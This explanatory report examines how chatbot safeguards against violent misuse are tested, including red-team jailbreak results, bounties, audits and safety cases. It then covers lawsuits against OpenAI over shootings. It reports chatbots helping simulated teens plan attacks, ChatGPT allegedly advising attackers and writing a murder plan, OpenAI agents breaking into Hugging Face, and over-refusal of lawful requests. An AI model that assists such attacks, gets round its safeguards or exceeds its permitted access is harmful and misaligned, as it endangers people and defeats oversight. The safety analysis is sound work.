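The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN on a test that the chatbots' developers did not control. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. They tested ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

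The simulated users started with grievances and emotional distress and moved gradually towards violence, according to eWEEK's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*. The researchers also planted clues that a chatbot could have noticed, such as racist remarks and antisemitic ideas, ASIS International reported.

The researchers analysed 720 responses, according to Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*. If they divided these evenly, each chatbot gave 72 responses, or four per scenario. The researchers counted how often each chatbot helped, refused, and discouraged the user from an attack. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%, ASIS International reported. Only My AI and Claude refused more often than not, and only Claude regularly discouraged the user, in 76% of its responses.

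Most of the companies that replied said their products had changed. Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models, Microsoft to new safety features in Copilot, and Meta to a "fix" that it did not describe, according to The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*. These replies may well be true, but only repeating the test on the current products could confirm them. The new test would need some new scenarios, since a company can train its chatbot to handle the published ones. Character.AI answered that its conversations are fictional and carry prominent disclaimers. This defence is weak because accurate advice about a real weapon is just as useful to a killer when it comes from a fictional character.

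Gizmodo called the findings limited in "scope and statistical rigor" but still alarming. With 72 responses, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, or more if answers within one scenario resemble each other. Perplexity and Meta AI differ by two responses, but chance cannot explain the gap between those two and Claude.

The more serious limits concern what the researchers measured. They did not compare a chatbot's help with what an attacker could get elsewhere, such as the address of a politician's office from a map. The test also could not show how often real teenagers have such conversations, or whether a company's reviewers would later have banned a real user or called the police.

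All 18 scenarios involved violent intent, so the scores also leave out the harm of refusing too much. CCDH argued that Claude's results prove that "effective safety mechanisms clearly exist" and asked why other companies don't use them. The argument is convincing for conversations like these. But in the study of students who defend computer networks, an older version of Claude also refused more lawful requests than its rivals, so a company that copied Anthropic's caution might do the same.

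### Expert attackers

Testing a chatbot with a fixed list of requests doesn't show how it handles a criminal who changes approach after a refusal. Developers therefore hire red teams, groups of people who attack a system with its owner's permission and report what they find. Some of the most informative public results come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023.

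The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested. With these jailbreaks, they obtained forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Two later results concern hacking. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the Institute's red team had defeated the safeguards of the newest ChatGPT. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Institute's findings on GPT-5.6, which Penligent summarised.

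| Made public | System | Forbidden subject | Expert effort needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A leading model from 2024 or 2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Another leading model, released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| May 2026 | The newest ChatGPT at the time | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, before its release | Hacking | Often a matter of hours, with success in every round of testing |

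The first two rows show a fortyfold increase in effort, which the Institute attributes to extra layers of safeguards and faster repairs. However, it compared only two systems, and biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects. The rows on hacking can't show whether safeguards improved further in 2026, because they concern a different subject and the testers had different kinds of access.

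For GPT-5.6, the testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the program that monitors the model. In earlier work on biology, OpenAI also gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. Testers with such access find weaknesses faster than an ordinary criminal could, so the times in the table probably understate how long a criminal working alone would need to develop the same attack.

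A criminal may not have to develop a jailbreak himself. The 10-minute result was quick because the weakness was already public and the tester only had to find and apply it. If one skilled person spends seven hours on a jailbreak and posts it online, anyone else can use it within minutes until the developer notices.

Protection varies widely between products. The UK AI Security Institute found that simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that a chatbot answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Safeguards were often much weaker outside biology, and attacks on open-weight models were very fast.

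*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak attempt, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed, and the estimated cost of a jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

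GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in the same month that OpenAI disclosed that the British testers had succeeded in every round. The two results are compatible because the British team had privileged access and tested the model before its release, and OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses the team reported. FAR.AI's figure is only a lower limit on the cost of getting through. The novice whom Clymer and colleagues describe may have up to $30,000, about twice FAR.AI's estimate, so the result doesn't rule out that such a person could get through.

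### Bounties and audits

In a public bounty programme, the developer pays anyone who reports a way past the safeguards. A bounty may attract thousands of people with different languages, hobbies and ideas, whereas a company can employ perhaps a few dozen red-team members, who tend to think alike after a while. Software companies have long paid for reports of security flaws. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have examined how far such practices suit AI safeguards.

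The size of the payment matters because a person who discovers a universal jailbreak can also sell it to criminals. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer should even buy jailbreaks on black markets if they cost less than a novice might conceivably spend. This would give the developer an early warning of what criminals can get, but it would also pay the sellers and encourage them to find more. A fixed public bounty mostly avoids this drawback.

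If nobody claims a bounty, the safeguards may be strong, or the reward may have been too small to attract skilled people. Organisers should therefore publish how many people took part and how long they worked. Competitions can supply such data for many models at once. The UK AI Security Institute ran one with the security company Gray Swan and used it to check whether more capable models resist attacks better. Capability explained less than a tenth of the differences in resistance, so customers cannot assume that a more capable model is safer.

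An audit examines the company instead of the chatbot. A red team can show that a filter blocks a request on the day of the test, but the company may later switch the filter off for some customers to save money. An auditor can compare the company's public promises with its settings, logs and human reviewers' records. The auditor can check, for example, whether reviewers read flagged conversations within the promised time or closed hundreds of them unread. The companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 have not yet shown how thorough those audits will be.

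An auditor who only confirms that a procedure exists gives little assurance, since a company may faithfully follow a bad procedure. Audits and red-team attacks work best together, because the red team tests whether the safeguards can work and the auditor checks whether the company uses them.

### What a clean result means

Testers sometimes find nothing wrong, and it is tempting to conclude that nothing is wrong. Suppose Harbour's maker sends its chatbot 3,000 harmful requests, chosen at random from the kind that it expects, and the chatbot refuses them all. If p is the true share of such requests that get through, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row is (1 − p)^3,000. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

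(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how often a safeguard might fail even if it has passed every test. After n attempts without a failure, the failure rate may still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 clean attempts, for example, it may still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 dangerous answers if users made a million dangerous requests. To show that no more than one such request in a million gets through, the company would need about three million clean attempts.

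Even the limit of 0.1% depends on the attempts being independent. If the testers had only 30 ideas and reworded each one 100 times, they may in effect have made 30 attempts. The rule of three would then give a limit of about 10%.

The calculation does not hold for an attacker who adapts, because he does not choose his requests at random. If one wording in 10,000 gets past Harbour's safeguards, the company would miss it in 3,000 random attempts about 74% of the time. A criminal who finds that wording will use it for every question, so the safeguards will fail against him close to 100% of the time. If he posts it, the failure rate will also rise for everyone who reads the post.

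An attacker can also succeed through persistence. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. OpenAI accounts for this in a test with attacking programs that can change their approach after each answer. The model passes a test of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Companies should report such results for several values of n, because a model that looks excellent after one attempt may look poor after 100.

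### From test results to a safety case

No test can prove that a chatbot will never help a criminal, so a developer has to argue that the remaining risk is small enough. Engineers in other industries call such an argument a safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The developer can argue that the model is unable to give dangerous help, or that it is able to but its safeguards prevent it. As models improve, fewer developers can use the first argument. OpenAI has classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, so the company has to rely on the second argument for hacking.

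The UK AI Security Institute published its principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025. In the five-step process, the developer begins by stating which attackers and harms the safeguards must deal with and describing the safeguards. It then gathers evidence and ends by arguing that the evidence is good enough. Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the Institute, applied these principles to an invented AI assistant.

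In one example, experts write a set of requests that someone planning the crime would need to make. Red team members then try to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member succeeds with and how long it takes. Graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give).

Banning the red team's accounts would slow the test down, so the developer instead tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. To determine how much time to add, a separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

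The developer then has to work out whether that much effort would deter criminals. Clymer and colleagues use a mathematical model of uplift. In a simplified version with invented numbers, everyone who works on an attack for long enough succeeds.

| Situation | Months of work needed | People willing to work that long, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 12 | 2 |
| Chatbot without safeguards | 4 | 20 |
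| Chatbot with safeguards | 10 | 3 |

The unprotected chatbot would lead to 18 additional attacks per decade, while the protected one would lead to only one because getting around its safeguards takes six months. If the developer decided in advance to accept no more than two, it may release the protected chatbot. The full method replaces the fixed times with a curve, since an attacker's chance of success rises gradually with the time he spends.

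The result depends heavily on estimates that nobody can check. If real attackers are more skilled than the red team and need only two months to get past the safeguards, the whole attack takes six months. Perhaps 12 people per decade would persist that long, and the chatbot would lead to ten additional attacks instead of one. Experts must guess how many people are willing to spend six or ten months on a mass murder, with hardly any data to guide them. Clymer and colleagues try to compensate by being cautious throughout, for example by using a red team that is more competent than the average novice.

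A written safety case at least exposes those assumptions. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the main claim depends on several smaller ones: that the requests are representative, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the released ones, that the model behaves the same way in tests as with real users, and that the company will keep the safeguards in place. A critic who doubts only one of these claims can ask for better evidence on that point, whereas a general assurance that the product is safe offers no specific claims to examine. But a tidy argument can also make weak numbers look more reliable than they are, and the example covers only a hosted assistant and novice attackers, so it would not justify releasing an open-weight model.

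### Testing and repair after release

A safety case becomes outdated once millions of people can attack the product. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release and watch social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. In their example, the developer adds every jailbreak it finds to the training data and updates the model and its filters every 24 hours.

They also require the developer to act before the risk reaches the limit. Suppose repairs take up to a month and the company in the invented example accepts no more than two additional attacks per decade. A jailbreak is spreading, and the estimate rises from 1.0 to 1.6 in a month. At that pace, the estimate will reach 2.2 a month later, so the company must begin repairs at 1.6, although that is still below the limit. If it can't repair the weakness in time, it has to restrict access to the chatbot.

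Developers need to test their fixes, because a patch may stop the reported wording but miss a slight variation, or it may block harmless questions. OpenAI retested Astra with old jailbreaks and systematic variations of them and found no substantial regressions. It also searched for new methods, found further jailbreaks that produced help with attack code, and took measures against them. Penligent noted that the British testers expected more work on GPT-5.6 to uncover attacks like the ones OpenAI had fixed.

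Developers can't repair copies of an open-weight model that users have already downloaded, so the built-in safeguards have to last. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective and left the models' other abilities largely intact, but its effects might not survive further training by a user.

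### Tests that the developer controls

Most of the detailed evidence about safeguards comes from companies that want to sell the product. The developer usually picks the testers, pays them and decides what they can see. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had four private red-team companies attack its safeguards through a special connection that showed them which layer had blocked a request. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is encouraging, particularly because the testers had more information than an ordinary attacker would.

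To qualify, however, a jailbreak had to open up forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the relevant work. A trick that got a single dangerous answer might not count, and OpenAI did not report how many lesser weaknesses the four companies found. It also described these engagements as part of long-standing relationships. Testers who know the system can attack it better, but a company that depends on OpenAI for repeat business has some reason not to embarrass it. A developer could reduce these doubts by setting the criteria before the test and letting the testers publish their findings without its approval.

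Government testers need the developer's cooperation, even though they don't need its money. The UK AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could end it. The Institute also withholds the names of the systems in its comparison of safeguards. This protects its access to the companies and avoids pointing criminals to the weakest product, but it also prevents customers from avoiding that product. FAR.AI names the models it ranks, which puts more pressure on the developers at the bottom.

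Developers have good reason to keep some test results secret, because a full account of a successful attack would help other attackers. OpenAI's published documents on GPT-5.6 and Astra only summarize longer internal reports on the safeguards, which the company's leaders used to approve the releases. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished material contains only dangerous details or also unfavorable results. An auditor or regulator with access to the full reports could check that the summaries are fair without publishing the attacks. Otherwise, the public may see the full reports only if a victim sues and a judge orders the company to produce them.

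## Defending the safeguards in court after a crime

Victims who sue a developer can demand its internal test results and ask a judge or jury to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026) reports more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting then filed another 30 in one day. Judges have so far ruled mainly on procedure, so lawyers predicting the outcomes have to reason from older cases about therapists, publishers and manufacturers.

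### What a victim has to prove

Most of these victims claim negligence. They must prove that the company owed them a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others), that it breached this duty, that the breach caused their injury, and that the injury was foreseeable. In a civil case, they must show that each point is more likely than not.

Duty is often the hardest point. American law generally doesn't oblige anyone to rescue a stranger or control another adult. A man who overhears a murder plot in a bar, for example, generally has no duty to report it. The main exception is a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the victim, such as a jailer has with a prisoner. But people who act, rather than merely fail to act, usually owe ordinary care to anyone they might foreseeably hurt. The victims claim both that OpenAI should have called the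 police, which depends on a special relationship, and that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack, which may not.

To decide whether there was a breach, courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose Harbour's maker could pay reviewers $5 million a year to read flagged conversations about weapons, and that this would prevent one death every two years. If a court values a life at $12 million, P × L is 0.5 × $12 million = $6 million a year, so the company should hire the reviewers. But suppose the reviewers also send the police to 1,000 harmless people a year, at an average cost to each of $2,000 in distress and legal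 fees. The burden rises to $7 million, and the company may reasonably decide against it. Juries rarely calculate like this, but they face the same question about how much the false alarms should count.

Even when the company was plainly careless, victims can lose because they can't prove that its carelessness caused the harm. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the police would have visited an attacker after a report, a 60% chance that the visit would have led them to remove her guns or get her treatment, and a 70% chance that this would have prevented an attack months later. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 34%, which is less than even, so the victims would lose.

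Foreseeability matters because a deliberate crime by someone else usually relieves a careless company of responsibility, unless the risk of that kind of crime is what made its conduct careless. OpenAI can hardly deny that some users will plan violence, since it discusses this in its own policies. The dispute is whether it had to foresee violence in general or this user's attack in particular.

### Other grounds for a claim

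| Claim | What the victim must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | Duty towards strangers, and proof that more care would have prevented the crime |
| Defective design | The chatbot was unreasonably dangerous as built | Whether a chatbot's words count as a product |
| Failure to warn | The company hid or played down a danger it knew about | A warning would not stop a user who wants to kill |
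| Negligent entrustment | The company supplied something dangerous to a person it should have known was unfit to have it | Knowledge about that particular user |
| Aiding and abetting | The company knew about the wrong and gave substantial help | Usually no employee knew |

A victim who sues over a defective design may not need to prove carelessness. But courts have long distinguished products from ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product claim from two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia. The court said the ideas in a book were not a product, though it compared aeronautical charts to a compass, which is a product. An answer from ChatGPT has features of both a book's ideas and a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, so far as they concerned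 the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

Victims who sue often have to show that a safer design was feasible. Comparisons between chatbots can help show this. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, Claude regularly discouraged simulated attackers, while most of its rivals helped them.

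"Failure to warn" has two meanings in these cases. In product law, it means the company did not tell users or the public about the product's dangers. The Tumbler Ridge families mainly complain that OpenAI did not tell the police about a dangerous user, which is a negligence claim.

Aiding and abetting carries the most blame and is the hardest to prove. In 2023 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the terrorists' posts. The companies had treated those posts like anyone else's. A chatbot that writes advice for one user gives much more direct help, but the victims still have to show that somebody at the company knew about the crime, and the fact that a program processed the user's message is probably not enough to show that.

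### Where the cases stand

| Case | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Florida State University: victims' suits | OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the widow's suit, and she has replied |
| Florida's civil suit | Back in state court, with a request to halt new models |
| Florida's criminal inquiry | Announced in April 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge: families, survivors and British Columbia | OpenAI has asked the federal court to send the cases to Canada and to dismiss them |
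| Connecticut murder and suicide | A federal judge refused in April to dismiss one of two suits |
| North Carolina murder plan | Filed in November |
| California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in | Filed in November |

### The shooting at Florida State University

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded at least five at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty, PBS reported. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on which gun and ammunition to use, and on where and when he would find the most potential victims, according to Fortune (2026).

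One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, a regional vice president of a catering company who was on campus for work. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in May 2026. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT identified the accused gunman's guns from photographs and explained how to use them. It argues that his conversations, taken together, would have shown "any thinking human" that he was planning an imminent attack, but that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" or was not designed to. According to News4JAX (2026), Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT told him how many victims it usually takes to attract national attention and that no one at OpenAI reviewed the exchanges. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment.

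Joshi's complaint shows how hard causation can be to prove. She alleges that ChatGPT explained how to load and operate a shotgun, but also that the shotgun failed to fire and the gunman switched to a handgun. She will therefore have to connect her husband's death to other advice, such as ChatGPT's answers about the handgun or about when the student union was busiest.

OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT merely provided factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that the company, in its request for dismissal, argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. That defence is fairly strong if he asked only ordinary questions about guns and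 campus life, but much weaker if he combined them with talk of mass shootings, because OpenAI designed its monitoring to look for such patterns.

*FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor filed another federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies. Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins have also sued OpenAI in the same court. Unlike Joshi's suit, Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* and Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

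### Florida's suit and criminal inquiry

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when it filed its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in Highlands County. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although the chatbot had given users dangerous medical advice and helped them plan several killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the state wants civil penalties and changes such as limits on collecting children's data.

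About half of the ten counts PPC Land listed concern unfair or deceptive business practices. These counts may be easier to prove than the negligence and product claims, because Florida can argue that OpenAI misled consumers about safety without having to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The company argued that the suit raised questions of federal law because the state relies partly on a federal children's privacy statute. In September the federal court sent the case back because it had no jurisdiction over the state consumer claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The dispute took up most of the summer and did not resolve any questions about ChatGPT's safety.

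Later that month, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a judge for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Courts normally grant such orders only to a party that will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. A halt to all new models is poorly matched to the alleged harm, because Florida's examples concern models already in use, and it might even delay better safeguards.

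Uthmeier's separate criminal inquiry grew out of an earlier investigation that he widened to consider criminal charges, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). Under Florida law, a person who aids or counsels a crime is as guilty as the one who commits it, but prosecutors would have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. A company can intend something only through its people, and nobody has shown that an employee knew about the conversations. Prosecutors could instead allege manslaughter by culpable negligence, which requires reckless disregard for life, but that would also be an ambitious charge against a software company.

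### The Tumbler Ridge suits

The suits over the school shooting in British Columbia involve different facts, because OpenAI's staff had read some of the attacker's conversations and banned her account eight months before the attack. Seven families sued in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's design was inherently dangerous and that OpenAI had decided not to warn the police (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). In September, 30 more suits from students, teachers and a principal brought the total to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*).

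On 21 September, British Columbia's government also sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province says that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The victims accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack.

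The claimants allege that OpenAI's investigators found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", but that the public relations department, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them to protect the company's image. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the claimant thinks it is true but can't yet prove it. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. Internal emails could settle the dispute quickly if the cases reach the exchange of evidence.

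OpenAI first tried to move the cases to British Columbia. In September, it argued that the province's courts are best placed to judge questions about local police, mental health care, gun laws and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The argument is serious because much depends on what the Canadian police would have done with a report from OpenAI. But the people who decided not to make one worked for a company headquartered in California, and British Columbia's own government has chosen to sue there.

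The choice of court could change the result. Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering, and British Columbia's Apology Act prevents courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault. Altman's apology to the town would therefore do little to help the victims' case there, while an American court might well admit it as evidence. In Canada, however, OpenAI probably could not use the American defences based on free speech and Section 230.

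### Suits over other crimes

After a man in Connecticut killed his mother and himself, his estate and hers sued OpenAI separately in California. Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on 13 April that the existence of one suit was no reason to dismiss the other, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame for either death.

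A November 2026 lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and escape punishment, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If the records support this, the case would test the developer's duty more directly than the Florida shooting, because the plan had an identified victim and a request for it would have revealed the criminal purpose. OpenAI could not easily describe such an answer as neutral information.

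California's suit of 16 November concerns OpenAI's own AI agents, which broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit raises the same questions about reasonable care and foreseeability as cases involving a criminal user, but OpenAI can't blame a customer for the decision to attack.

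### The psychotherapist's duty to warn

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI denies that it has the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The duty arose from the murder of Tatiana Tarasoff in California in 1969. A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the student, but they questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later he killed her.

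Her parents sued, and in 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that the special relationship between therapist and patient creates a duty to the patient's potential victims. A therapist who realises, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court accepted that confidentiality matters in therapy but held that public safety can outweigh it.

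The duty has limits. In 1980 the same court considered the case of a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a five-year-old boy. The court found no duty to warn, because he had not named or described a particular victim. The duty also varies by state. A Florida appeals court declined to follow Tarasoff in 1991, although the legislature has since required psychiatrists to report certain threats.

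OpenAI has good arguments against being compared to a therapist. A therapist examines a few dozen patients in person, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom invent stories or hide their names. ChatGPT also holds no professional licence, and a duty that arose from every conversation would require OpenAI to judge the mental state of every user.

But the comparison with a therapist becomes more plausible once an employee trained in assessing threats has read a conversation. If the victims are right that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended calling the Canadian police, these employees did much of what the court expected of a therapist. California's courts have also found special relationships outside medicine. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable steps to protect students from foreseeable violence in class,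 in a case where one student had stabbed another in a laboratory.

A court could therefore reject a general duty to watch every user but recognise a narrow one for threats that trained staff have already judged credible. That would help the Tumbler Ridge victims more than Joshi, who alleges that nobody reviewed the conversations. The Tumbler Ridge victims might still have to show that the threat was against identifiable people, such as the pupils of a particular school.

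### What 1,800 refusals prove

OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It accuses the victims of quoting selectively from the attacker's conversations. The company used a similar defence in November 2025 against the family of a 16-year-old who had killed himself. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

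The number of refusals shows that the safeguards worked many times, but not how often they failed. A total of 1,800 refusals would mean the attacker got 200 answers if ChatGPT refused 90% of her harmful requests, but only about 18 if it refused 99%. A single useful answer about a weapon could matter more than hundreds of refusals, so a court would need to know what ChatGPT gave her as well as what it withheld.

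The number of refusals may also help the victims' case. OpenAI could have counted them while she was still alive, and a user whom the chatbot refuses hundreds of times is an obvious candidate for human review. The value of this evidence depends on what she asked for, since ChatGPT also refuses many requests unrelated to violence.

The victims also say that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI answers that after several safe responses, the shooter complained about the new model and said she would use another company's AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). If she got her most useful advice elsewhere, OpenAI played a smaller part in causing the attack. But she reportedly still used ChatGPT on the day of the shooting, and because she had been a heavy user, her remaining use could still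 have included a good deal of planning.

### Whether the law protects a chatbot's words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a bomb recipe on a social network, the victims generally can't sue the network as though it had written the recipe. The protection doesn't cover information that a company helped to create or develop.

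Joshi argues that this excludes ChatGPT, because it composes its answers and OpenAI developed the information used to train it. The strongest reply is that a language model recombines what other people wrote and responds to what the user asks. Courts have protected search engines that select and display extracts from websites. When ChatGPT quotes a web page or translates a user's own text, OpenAI may have a reasonable claim to the same protection.

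Advice that a chatbot writes itself is different from content supplied by others. If a gunman asks ChatGPT when a building is busiest, he supplies only the question, and ChatGPT writes the answer. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI output that goes beyond selecting or analysing others' content, though the court didn't decide the point. Altman told senators the same year that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. OpenAI nevertheless invoked it in the case of the 16-year-old, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

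Section 230 may matter even less to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim concerns what the company did with its knowledge rather than what it published. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California let a woman sue a modelling website that allegedly knew rapists were using it to find victims and had not warned her.

OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Joshi has replied that the amendment cannot protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI's position has some force because people have a right to receive information, and a court that punished factual answers about guns could also threaten encyclopedias and hunting magazines. However, the judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output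 was speech.

Even if chatbot output is speech, First Amendment protection has exceptions. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI will not make a similar concession. A general explanation of how a gun works will probably receive much more protection than a plan written for someone who has said they intend to commit murder. The First Amendment seems largely irrelevant to a claim that OpenAI failed to call the police.

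### The fight over the chat logs

OpenAI asked to keep the attacker's conversations secret while using statistics about them in its defense. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of the request. To justify secrecy, the company had cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the federal Stored Communications Act. The judge noted that the Canadian police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it, The Canadian Press reported. No one in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more that the request was pending. OpenAI also failed to show that the federal act covers ChatGPT or that the company could not consent to disclosure.

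The judge ordered the victims to file their complaints and most of their arguments publicly on 8 December. She allowed narrow redactions of practical instructions about weapons and explosives and of references to other people. The complete logs, which the province had attached to its complaint, stayed sealed while the parties negotiated redactions. One 90-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for the attacker, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*.

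The ruling concerns public access and does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. It may still affect that question, because if a company can't show that the Stored Communications Act covers its chatbot, it will find it harder to argue that the act discouraged it from calling the police.

### Records and the risk of knowing too much

A developer that wants to prove reasonable care needs records from before the crime. The most useful are probably these:

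- the criteria for police referrals, with the date of every change
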